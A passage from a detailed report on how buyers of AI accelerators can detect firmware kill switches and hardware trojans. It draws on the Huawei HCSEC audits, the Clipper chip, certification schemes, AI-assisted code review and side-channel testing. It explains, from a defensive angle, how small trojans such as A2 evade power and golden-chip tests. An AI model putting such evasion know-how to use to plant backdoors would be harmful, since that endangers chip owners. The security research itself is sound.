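The cheapest remedy is a public log of every signed image. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. The log's operator can prove that an image is in a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes. *Papaya* (2021) describes a system for training models on data that stays on users' phones, in which a phone will deal with a server program only if the program is in a log of this kind. A chip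 could likewise run firmware only if it is in the log.

A log makes it much harder to send one customer a secret version. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a log for Debian with this aim, which would also link every program to its source code and the person who authorised it. But in the example, the maker could put version 2 in the log and send it to everyone, since the new lines affect only the operator's serial numbers. The log would preserve the evidence, but somebody would have to read the source before January.

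Running the log needn't cost much. For example, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that uses Rekor, an existing log run by an independent non-profit. Paying people to inspect the entries costs more. Customers must also check that they all see the same log, because its operator could show one of them a false copy. *Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017) describes a log designed to withstand an attacker who persistently intercepts a user's connection. Publishing a firmware image also creates a security risk, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw and exploit it in chips that haven't been updated.

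Requiring a second signature would give stronger protection. The chip would accept an update only if it was signed by the maker and by either the operator or a third party the operator trusts. The operator's engineers would rebuild version 2, read the changes and refuse to sign if they found the serial-number check. This is the only remedy here that could stop version 2 before it ran and still let the operator install legitimate fixes.

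The chip would need a slot for the second key and boot code that requires both signatures, so the maker has to plan for co-signing before manufacture. The operator must also trust that the boot code has no secret exception. Review takes time, and new flaws are found often. Intel counted 55 in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024, about one a week. If the co-signer lost its key, nobody could update the chips again, so a sensible design might accept signatures from any three of five key holders.

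A regulator may object that a buyer with a veto could block changes to the location or licence mechanism. A treaty could give the second key to a joint body instead, but governments might then pressure that body.

The operator can refuse updates today. If it had kept version 1, its chips would still be running on 2 January, but with a serious security flaw. This may be acceptable in an isolated data centre, where outsiders have few ways in. The drawbacks grow with time, because Nvidia typically ships its firmware with the driver and tells users to match the version of the open part of the driver to the rest of the package. Keeping old firmware will often mean keeping an old driver, and eventually doing without new AI software. Refusal would not work under the flexible mechanism that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose, which could block a chip after about three months without an update.

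Revoking a signing key makes a chip stop accepting firmware signed with it. Baker and colleagues recommend this as protection against a designer that abuses its power to sign updates. It protects the operator only if someone other than the designer can order it, and it comes too late for a chip that a harmful update has already disabled. If the chip checks for revoked keys every time it starts, revoking the key that signed its installed firmware will also stop that firmware from running. A safer design would keep running the installed firmware and refuse only new firmware signed with the revoked key. The operator would then need another trusted party with a valid key to supply security fixes.

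### What accelerator makers publish

As of 2026, buyers of Nvidia's accelerators can't make a reproducible build of the firmware that controls them, because the company hasn't published the source. Even its open kernel driver depends on the closed GPU System Processor. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a respondent knew of no plans to publish other parts of "our GPU driver stack". Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports 62 MB of binaries for three generations of Nvidia's desktop GPUs.

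Buyers without the source code can still compare hashes of the firmware they receive. If the hashes matched across companies in several countries, it would be less likely that Nvidia had made a special version for one customer, but the comparison would not reveal a backdoor that Nvidia had sent to everyone.

AMD has also supplied accelerator firmware in binary form. Around the time of Linux 6.7, Phoronix found firmware files for AMD's Instinct accelerators in the same public collection as Nvidia's. Openness was a constant theme at an AMD event in 2026, but Phoronix's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) mentions only open drivers, AI software and start-up code for CPUs, not source code for Instinct firmware.

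Tenstorrent, a smaller maker of AI chips, is more open. It publishes the source code of the firmware for its Blackhole accelerator cards under a licence that lets others use and change it. According to Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards*, this firmware resets the chip, controls its voltage and clock speed, enforces power limits and reports its condition. Someone building a kill switch could use these functions, so it is valuable to be able to read their code. But the project's code repository, Tenstorrent's *TT-Zephyr-Platforms*, also refers to binary components, so outsiders may not be able to inspect all of it. A buyer would still have to rebuild the firmware image and check that it matches what is on the card.

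### Servers and cloud services

Progress has been faster on the firmware that starts a server's main processor. AMD is developing openSIL, open code that prepares its CPUs for use, to replace a closed package. The Polish company 3mdeb combined openSIL with coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's built-in start-up software, on a Gigabyte server board with an AMD EPYC processor. Coreboot's September 2026 release included initial support for the board, according to Phoronix's *Coreboot 26.09 Released With Framework Laptop 12 Support, AI Review Comment Policy*.

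According to Klotz's *First open-source firmware for AM5 officially launches* (2026), 3mdeb also released the first open-source firmware for AMD's current desktop platform. Linux Stans' *AMD Ryzen Gets Open-Source Firmware, Finally* (2026) reports that this firmware contains 79.1% less closed code than the board's original software. It works on one motherboard with one family of processors. These projects could help secure the server around an accelerator, but they don't make the accelerator's own firmware open source.

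Some cloud software already passes the full test. Using public instructions, Wilde and colleagues reproduced the program that the messaging service Signal uses to find a user's contacts, and Microsoft's framework for confidential applications on AMD processors. A redesign helped Secret Network, a blockchain platform. Nobody outside the project could reproduce its older Intel version, because the build included an undisclosed key, but the researchers fully matched a newer version for AMD. On a newer Intel technology, they matched only two of the five measurements and did not learn why the other three differed.

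For software that is hard to reproduce exactly, *Kettle* (2026) proposes attested builds. The compiler runs inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the source to the finished image. Outsiders then don't need to reproduce the image exactly, but they must trust the maker of the processor that signed the statement. Nvidia could compile its firmware on an AMD or Intel machine, which would reassure a buyer who distrusted only Nvidia, but not one who feared that the US government could pressure all three companies.

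The reproducible cloud programs similarly depend on a processor maker. Someone who rebuilds Signal's program and gets a matching hash still relies on Intel's processor and its closed firmware to report accurately what the server is running.

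## Audits by outsiders with confidential access

A chipmaker that won't publish its design or firmware source may still let a few outsiders read them if they agree to keep them confidential. The operator of the 10,000 accelerators would then rely on those readers' judgement and on their freedom to report what they find. Huawei and the British government tried this for more than a decade, and an oversight board published annual reports on the results for part of that time. The equipment was for phone and broadband networks, but the British government had the same concern as the operator, that the manufacturer itself might be untrustworthy.

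### Who paid and who did the work

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed a contract for Huawei equipment in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until the following year, according to *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a June 2013 parliamentary report by the Intelligence and Security Committee. As other networks bought from Huawei, the government pressed the company to let British experts examine its products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

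Huawei paid all the centre's costs and employed its staff. In January 2013 there were 22 of them, all British and with security clearance. The director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and he alone reported to managers in China. GCHQ argued that Huawei's own employees could influence the company's engineers more easily than contractors could, and could use its internal database of defects. The committee answered that better engineering would not protect the country against vulnerabilities created on purpose. It thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks of Huawei "effectively policing themselves".

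The UK government left the Huawei evaluation centre's staff on the company's payroll anyway. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, explained that Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. An auditor of AI accelerators would face the same obstacle with any RTL (the code that describes a chip's design) that the chipmaker licenses from other companies. The review recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of the centre's senior staff and chair a new oversight board.

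That board began work in 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Each year it commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. The accountants found no major problems, but they did not assess the technical work, because that was GCHQ's job.

### What the staff could see

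For its first 16 months, the centre lacked some of the code it needed. Huawei did not release both the code for individual products and the platform code beneath them until March 2012. Later rules gave the company 30 days to supply source code and 12 weeks to supply hardware. In 2020 it supplied the hardware late for six of nine requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), though the Oversight Board judged that the delays did no harm.

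Even with full access, auditors had too much code to read. GCHQ told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that the equipment's software had more than a million lines and that it was "just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of finding everything. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a visit to Shanghai in June 2018, when Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, then picked a component themselves and queried Huawei's live development database. They chose OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, and found that Huawei let its products use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL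 versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

### What they found in the code

Huawei had promised to improve, so the centre compared two major versions of the company's 4G base station software. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. The newer one had six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

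The centre also examined a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources. Huawei's own rules called for safe versions of the functions that copy memory, because the unsafe versions can let an attacker overwrite other data. About 11% of direct calls to these functions used the unsafe versions. In places, a line of source code redefined a safe function's name so that the compiler substituted the unsafe function, and an auditor reading the rest of the file would see only the safe name. The oversight board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

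In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The 2013 review had likewise said that all the vulnerabilities found by then "could be explained as" design weaknesses or coding errors. Both judgements may well be right, but neither rules out a backdoor disguised as a mistake.

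### Why the source could not be matched to the network

The auditors read source code, but the networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. The centre therefore tried to rebuild the products from source and confirm that the results were equivalent to Huawei's binaries. It began with four products, and by early 2019 it had a repeatable build of only one, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that build because it depended on software versions that their networks did not have.

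The problem was how Huawei built its software. The virtual machines it used for compiling contained source code and other leftovers from previous builds. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The HCSEC Oversight Board said the centre could not be confident that the code it examined was exactly the code used to build the binaries in British networks.

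Huawei was able to fix this once its customers insisted. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, the company supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's standard. It also promised matching builds for everything it sold to British carriers from that December.

### Limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks from Huawei's role in critical networks were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave "only limited assurance", and the board's assessment was the same in 2019. The board said that Huawei's engineering made the risks hard to manage in the long term and that it had seen no credible plan to fix this. It stressed that it was not calling the networks less safe than before. Huawei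 had promised to spend $2 billion over five years, but had not said on what.

These criticisms deserve a lot of weight because the board, which included Huawei executives, approved the report unanimously. Huawei (2019) still announced that the report confirmed its equipment "has no backdoors". The board had not said that. The NCSC had given an opinion about what caused the defects it knew of, which is little evidence of whether the equipment had functions that nobody found.

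If a centre like this had a 30% chance of finding a deliberate backdoor and recognising it as one, a clean report would lower the operator's suspicion from 5% to about 3.6%. A denial by the maker lowered it only to 4.8%. The centre was far better at showing how well Huawei wrote software, which helped network operators whether or not they suspected sabotage.

### How the arrangement weakened

The centre kept finding serious flaws. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes one from 2019 that Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it. But in 2020 outside events made the audits harder to run. American sanctions on Huawei also applied to the centre, so Huawei had to move it into a separate company. After further American rules restricted how Huawei could obtain chips, the NCSC worried that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products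 and advised operators to stop buying them. A contract dispute limited which products the NCSC could choose to evaluate, although the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose. The director's written authority from Huawei also lapsed in December 2020, and Huawei renewed it late.

Public reporting then stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says that no annual report had come out since 2021 and relays a claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve one. The government later ended the board's work, citing "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. A foreign buyer that relied on the published reports would have lost its evidence because of a decision in London, without any change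 in the equipment.

### The Clipper chip

The American government had tried a smaller confidential review in 1993, for the Clipper chip. It kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, secret so that nobody could build compatible devices that lacked the official means of access. To reassure the public, it invited 11 experts to study the cipher, six of whom declined. Reviewers had to obtain security clearance and agree to announce their findings without describing how the cipher worked.

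The five who accepted found no significant risk that someone would break the cipher by a shortcut (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*). They extended their review to other components because the security of a call depended on the whole system. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, used a prototype card and no classified documents to find a flaw in the protocol around the cipher.

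Before each conversation, a Clipper device sent a 128-bit field containing the call's encryption key, which was itself encrypted so that officials could recover it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if a 16-bit checksum in that field was valid. A random field passes this check once in 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze's card could try one about every 38 milliseconds, so finding a forged field that passed took about 42 minutes on average. With a forged field, two people could use the government's cipher while sending officials a useless key.

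The panel's opinion of the cipher has held up. The government published Skipjack in June 1998, and within about a week Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a variant that left out three of its 320 XOR operations, though not Skipjack itself (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). The flaw Blaze found would have hurt the government, which wanted access, because it let users escape a declared function. An audit of an accelerator's licence check could fail in the same way, by approving the signature scheme but missing an error in the rules for using it.

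### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Makers already submit many security products to confidential review to get them certified. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, the maker writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions and the threats they should withstand. The maker then hires a licensed laboratory to test the product against that document, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work. From the scheme's middle levels up, the laboratory also reads source code or circuit designs.

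The laboratory looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and assumes that the maker wants to fix them. A maker hiding a capability could leave the component that contains it out of the security target. Even skilled evaluators miss unintentional flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed that Infineon's security chips leaked information about the secret number that ECDSA uses for each signature. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

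FIPS 140-3 is a narrower American and Canadian standard for the parts of a product that perform cryptography. A laboratory checks, among other things, that each approved algorithm gives the right answers and that the product protects its keys. Products containing Dual_EC_DRBG passed under the previous version of the standard because they implemented an approved algorithm correctly. A certificate covers only a particular version of a product, so a buyer who installs an urgent firmware fix may be running code that no laboratory has tested.

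The operator could reasonably use either certificate as evidence that an outsider can't easily steal the key from its location responder, but not as evidence of whether another processor on the same chip can use that key.

### Firmware reviews under OCP S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, launched a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google. A maker hires a security company from an approved list and gives it the firmware's source code. The security company sends its full findings to the maker and signs a short report for publication, which identifies the firmware by version and hash and lists the remaining vulnerabilities.

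The published hash makes this more useful to the operator than a certificate for a product line. The operator can compare it with the hash its chips attest to and learn whether they are running the firmware that was reviewed. It should also ask whether the reviewers built that image themselves. If the maker gave them the hash along with the source, they could not confirm that the source produces that firmware, which was also the auditors' problem in Banbury.

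It is unclear whether any AI accelerator has had a S.A.F.E. review that covered all its firmware. A review of the root of trust alone would leave out the control processors that manage the rest of the chip. The programme also aims mainly to find vulnerabilities, and the maker selects and pays the reviewer.

### Choosing the auditor and setting the terms

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever does the hiring. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80%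 less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Chip buyers could copy most of this. A group of buyers or governments could collect a fee from the maker, choose the auditor and rotate the work among several firms. Repeating the measurements is harder, since nobody knows the right answer for a real chip. An independent team could instead insert 20 trojans into a copy of the RTL and see how many the auditors find. If the auditors found 15, they would probably catch about three-quarters of similar trojans in the real design, but a smaller share of better-hidden ones.

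The auditor needs access to every component that can use a key, read the owner's data or stop the chip. It should be able to run its own tools, choose which files and databases to examine, and build the firmware from source. The buyer should supply the sample chips from its own delivery, because the maker could prepare samples with no hidden capabilities. A team as large as the one in Banbury would cost about $7.6 million a year at an assumed $200,000 a person, or 2.5% of the price of the 10,000 accelerators. Several buyers could share the cost.

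Makers will want to keep trade secrets out of the published findings, but the findings can still be critical. The HCSEC Oversight Board required the owner's consent before anyone disclosed its information, yet the board produced critical reports without a confidential annex. The contract should set a publication date in advance and let the maker remove design details but not conclusions. It should also require the auditor to tell buyers if access ends early. Otherwise, a dishonest maker could stop the audit when it was close to finding a hidden capability, and buyers couldn't tell a suppressed result from a clean one. A regulator that asks for documents, as China did in the H20 dispute, would learn far more from an audit on terms like these than from a file the maker had assembled.

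Each new version could contain hidden capabilities. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. On that schedule, an accelerator that received new firmware every three months would run eight versions in two years, and seven might go without a full evaluation. The auditor could co-sign updates, with a fast procedure for urgent fixes, but a dishonest maker would try to use that procedure. New production runs also need checking, since makers often change the silicon to fix bugs.

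Bounties can attract people whom no committee would have picked. In 2024 Apple offered up to $1 million for certain attacks on its cloud AI servers and released software images for researchers to inspect. A bounty for proof of an undeclared function could attract an engineer who worked on it, if the contract protected them from lawsuits. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a chip has no hidden functions when almost nobody has access to the design, and anyone who found a working kill switch might be able to sell it to an intelligence agency for more.

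### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads have a similar problem. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a weapon, but the owner won't let them see detailed measurements because these would reveal the weapon's design. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors with an "information barrier". The detector measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light.

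The inspector then worries that the owner has rigged the detector's light, and the owner worries that the detector stores secrets. From 2007, Britain and Norway addressed both worries by developing a simple detector together, so that each side knew every part. Another safeguard is to build several identical units and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor. They reasoned that nobody could have sabotaged a chip made decades earlier, when nobody foresaw this use.

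A chip audit could borrow the yes-or-no device. The maker and the operator could jointly assemble an offline computer that takes in the secret RTL, runs agreed formal proofs and displays only whether each one passed. A similar machine could compile the secret firmware and show whether its hash matches the one the chips report. The operator would get these results without seeing the RTL or the firmware source.

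The comparison fails at several points, though. A radiation detector measures one or two known quantities, but the absence of hidden capabilities can't be measured that way, and a green light covers only the properties that someone specified. Joint development guards against tampering with a small instrument, but a buyer can't jointly develop an accelerator that the maker has already designed. Random selection doesn't help when every unit has the same backdoor. The maker could also give the offline computer a clean design that differs from the one it manufactured. And a detector is used during an inspection, while an accelerator runs for years and accepts new firmware throughout.

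### Whether AI makes review cheaper

The Banbury team had too few people for the amount of code it had to review, so a cheaper way to review code would help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Automated systems built by seven teams searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 that were already in the programs, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

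The security researcher Sean Heelan published less favorable results that May. He ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux code that contained a flaw he already knew. It found the flaw in eight runs and reported a false one in 28. When given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw only once, although another report described a real flaw that was new to him. Repeating a search is easy, but people then have to sort the true reports from the false.

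Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful code review. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD's code cost less than $20,000. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the price of computing is no longer what prevents an accelerator buyer from searching source code.

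Progress in analyzing binaries matters even more for closed chips, because an auditor who can read the shipped image needn't prove that it matches the source. In early 2026, the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and gave AI agents standard reverse-engineering tools to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half of them, and many of the models also reported backdoors in clean programs. Later models probably do better, but they would still need a decrypted image, which some makers won't provide.

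Most of these results concern accidental flaws, which a tool can often confirm by making the program crash. A serial-number check like the one in version 2 of the operator's firmware would not cause a crash, and the reviewer has to know what the firmware is supposed to do to recognise the check as a kill switch. The maker can also test its code against the same AI models first, as it can with trojan detectors. AI review therefore helps most when the auditor has a complete specification and reads every update.

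Confidentiality makes it harder for auditors to review source code with AI models. A chipmaker that allows access to its code only in a guarded building won't let auditors send it to an AI company's servers, particularly if that company works with a rival. The auditors would need to run a model inside the building, which today requires either an open-weight model or a special arrangement with the model's developer. They would also need hardware to run it on, and borrowing that hardware from the chipmaker under review would be unwise.

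## Electrical tests and side-channel measurements

The operator owns its 10,000 accelerators, so it can test them without the maker's cooperation, which an audit needs. It can send inputs to a chip and check the outputs, or record the chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions while the chip runs. These tests leave the chip intact, so the operator could run them on every chip it receives.

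### Functional testing

In functional testing, testers send inputs to a chip and compare its outputs with the specification. Chipmakers already do this at the factory to find manufacturing defects. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), engineers generate these tests from the trojan-free netlist to detect particular kinds of fault, such as a wire stuck at 0. A chip with a trojan that does nothing until its trigger arrives would normally pass them.

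Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, out of about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. At a billion tests a second, one chip would need about 585 years to try them all, while the whole order of 10,000 chips could divide the values and finish in about three weeks. A month of random testing on one chip has about a one in 7,000 chance of hitting the trigger. If the operator began with a 5% suspicion of such a trojan, a month of testing that found nothing should lower it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

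Even testing every chip in the order could not feasibly find a trigger that waits for two such values in a row. Date triggers are hard to test because a trojan can count the chip's own clock cycles, and at 1.7 billion cycles a second a 57-bit counter takes 2.7 years to fill. Testers can't speed up the count much, because a chip fails if its clock runs too fast. Restarting the chip would reset a simple counter, but a designer could have the chip burn a tiny fuse every month to keep a permanent record. Setting the server's date forward activates only a trojan that gets the date from the server.

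Testers can improve on random inputs by targeting events that seldom happen inside the chip, because a designer will probably build a trigger from them. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to processors whose design the buyer can't see. The researchers ran ordinary programs on an open-source processor and listed its rare events, such as a signal that was in its less common state no more than 5% of the time. A language model then wrote programs to provoke each event. The researchers ran 359 of these programs on a second processor, with the same instruction set but a different internal design, and provoked 253 of its 304 rare events (83%). On a third processor, based on RISC-V, they provoked 85%. For triggers that combine several rare events, coverage on the second processor ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the chip.

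Both targets were small simulated designs in which the researchers could see every internal signal. On a real closed chip, the buyer sees only outputs and may not notice that a trojan has been triggered. A secret 64-bit number is also much harder to hit than an event that occurs 5% of the time, and an open design would give no clue to the number. Nvidia's control processors follow the RISC-V standard, so someone could write similar test programs for them, but the chip would not run the programs without Nvidia's signature.

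### Side-channel fingerprinting

A dormant trojan still has physical effects. Its gates usually draw a little current, and its connections slow the wires they tap. If any of its gates switch, they also add to the chip's electromagnetic field. Engineers call these effects side channels because they reveal information about a chip through something other than its normal outputs.

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir et al., 2007) founded this line of research. It proposed that testers take a few chips from a batch, run the same inputs on each and record its power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Testers then take those chips apart to confirm that they are genuine. The recordings from these "golden chips" give a fingerprint, a description of how clean chips behave and how much they vary. Testers run the same inputs on the other chips in the batch, without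 taking them apart, and flag any chip whose recording doesn't fit the fingerprint.

The difficulty is that clean chips also differ from each other. The recording of chip i is a sum of four parts:

recordingᵢ = m + vᵢ + nᵢ + w

Here m is the average recording of a clean chip, vᵢ is chip i's deviation from that average caused by manufacturing, nᵢ is measurement noise, and w is the trojan's contribution. Averaging 10,000 repeated recordings reduces the noise by a factor of 100 but doesn't reduce vᵢ, which is the same in every recording. If manufacturing differences change a chip's power use by a few per cent, they will hide a trojan that adds 0.01%.

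Agrawal and colleagues got around this because manufacturing differences follow patterns. For example, a chip with slightly fast transistors may draw more current throughout the recording. Their method learns these patterns from the golden chips, removes them from each new recording and examines what is left. A trojan stands out if its current rises and falls in a way that doesn't fit the patterns.

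The researchers tried this on simulated encryption circuits with three levels of manufacturing variation. The trojans ranged from 1.4% of the main circuit's area down to 0.01%. Simple comparison missed the smallest ones, but the more elaborate method found them. Agrawal's team cautioned that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, far fewer than the H100's 80 billion, would require changes to how designers make chips.

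Later work gives further reasons for caution. Kocabas and Bayrakci's *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* criticises most studies of this kind for using unrealistic models of manufacturing variation or large trojans built around counters. Reda and co-authors say traditional tests are poor at detecting small trojans because of oversized chips and manufacturing variation. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan that switches off its own power supply while dormant, and showed that this could hide it from advanced fingerprinting.

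### How small a trojan would be in an accelerator

In an H100, 0.01% of the chip is 8 million transistors, enough for 200 copies of the complete licence checker that Petrie proposed. A trojan with a simple payload and a trigger that waits for two 64-bit values might need 1,000 transistors, or one eighty-millionth of the chip. As a share of its circuit, the smallest trojan in the 2007 experiment was 8,000 times larger. If the 1,000-transistor trojan drew power in proportion to its size, it would add about 9 microwatts to a chip that can draw 700 watts.

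The operator could improve these odds by measuring one small area at a time. The best external probe mentioned in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (Wang, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) is 0.1 mm across. An H100's silicon measures about 814 mm², so a circle of that width covers roughly 770,000 transistors, and a 1,000-transistor trojan would make up 0.13% of them. In theory, that is within the range of the 2007 experiment, but a real probe also picks up the surrounding circuits. The operator would have to remove the heat sink, cool the chip some other way and take readings through the back of the silicon at about 100,000 positions. It would also need to know what a clean chip's electromagnetic field looks like at each position.

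### The A2 trojan

Some trojans are far smaller than 1,000 transistors. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built one whose trigger is a single added gate. The gate moves a little charge from a nearby wire into a capacitor every time the wire switches between 0 and 1. The charge leaks away, so occasional switching has no effect. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills up and the trojan changes one bit in the processor.

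The researchers targeted the bit that records whether a program has full control of the machine. They connected the trigger to a wire that ordinary software seldom switches. An attacker's program could then start without special privileges and gain full control by making the wire switch rapidly.

Yang and colleagues had the trojan manufactured inside an open-source processor on a 65-nanometre chip. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, and its trigger was one gate among about 100,000. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, did not set it off at any of those temperatures. Even a test that set it off might not reveal it, because most software runs the same way with or without full privileges.

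The trojan barely affected the chip's power use and timing. While running the five ordinary programs, the chip drew between 16 and 24 milliwatts, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts either way. In simulations, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. It delayed the wire it tapped by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, or 0.03% of a clock cycle. Yang and colleagues argued from figures like these that A2 would escape the known side-channel defences, although they didn't test it against each one. The argument is convincing for total power use, since the trojan drew less power than the measurement error, even before allowing for differences between chips.

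A2 was meant to show what an attacker at a foundry could do with only the finished layout and the empty spaces in it. A malicious designer could add the same gate more easily while preparing the layout. The published RTL would not contain the gate, so reviewing the RTL or formally proving properties of it would not reveal the gate.

Yang and colleagues recommended checking a chip's behaviour while it runs. In *R2D2*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) proposed a circuit that monitors selected wires and interrupts the processor if one switches abnormally often. They reported that the circuit detected an A2-style trojan in simulation, and later built both the circuit and the trojan into a 130-nanometre test chip. Investigators in a project at CHEST, a US research centre for hardware security, propose recognising analog trojans by the current they draw, and warn that the triggers can take arbitrarily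 long to fire.

A chip's designer has to build in a detector like R2D2 and decide which wires it watches. An honest designer could use it to catch a dishonest foundry, but a designer who had added a hidden trigger would leave that trigger's wire off the list.

### Why golden chips fail when the designer is the suspect

Fingerprinting works by subtraction. If only the suspect chip has a trojan, comparing its recording with a golden chip's leaves w, the trojan's contribution, plus noise and manufacturing differences. If the designer put the trojan in every chip, the golden chip g contains it too. Leaving out measurement noise, the difference is

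(m + w + vᵢ) − (m + w + v_g) = vᵢ − v_g

The trojan has cancelled out, whatever its size. Better probes and longer measurements don't help.

The test could even mislead the operator. Suppose it flags one chip in 100 only because of manufacturing differences, and the operator tests 10,000 accelerators that all contain the same backdoor. It would flag about 100 of them, none because of the backdoor. The operator might return those 100 chips and trust the other 9,900.

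The operator can still use fingerprinting to check whether its chips are alike. If a laboratory later destroys five of them to image the silicon, matching fingerprints would give the operator some reason to think that the five represent the rest. The operator could also compare its chips with a few obtained from buyers in other countries, to check whether the maker had shipped it a special version. In both cases, the test could reveal a large extra circuit but probably not one with only 1,000 transistors.

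### Attempts to do without a golden chip

Several groups have replaced the golden chip with another reference. Each replacement depends on an assumption that a dishonest designer could break.

*LASCA* (2020) describes earlier work that predicted the behaviour of clean chips from a trusted simulation model and from measurements of small test structures on the silicon, which show how the manufacturing turned out. *LASCA* uses signal delays rather than power use, because only a large trojan changes power use noticeably. To measure a delay, testers raise the clock speed until a signal arrives too late. For an accelerator, however, only the designer has the files needed to simulate the whole chip, and if the design contains a backdoor, a simulation made from it would include the backdoor's effects in its prediction of normal behaviour.

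Other methods compare different regions of the same chip. Manufacturing differences tend to affect neighbouring regions in similar ways, so the comparison cancels out much of the variation. This approach might suit a Blackwell chip, which has 192 main computing units of the same type. A large enough circuit added to one unit would make that unit differ from the other 191. A designer could evade this comparison by adding the circuit to all 192 units, or by putting it in the GPU System Processor, which has no counterpart elsewhere on the chip.

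A third kind of reference is the same chip at another time, since its emissions should change when a trojan becomes active. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, recorded the electromagnetic field of an encryption circuit on an FPGA during 1,000 encryptions. They turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time, used an image-recognition network to summarise the images, and had software sort the results into groups. Recordings of the clean circuit formed one group, while those made with each of four trojans formed a normal group and an abnormal one.

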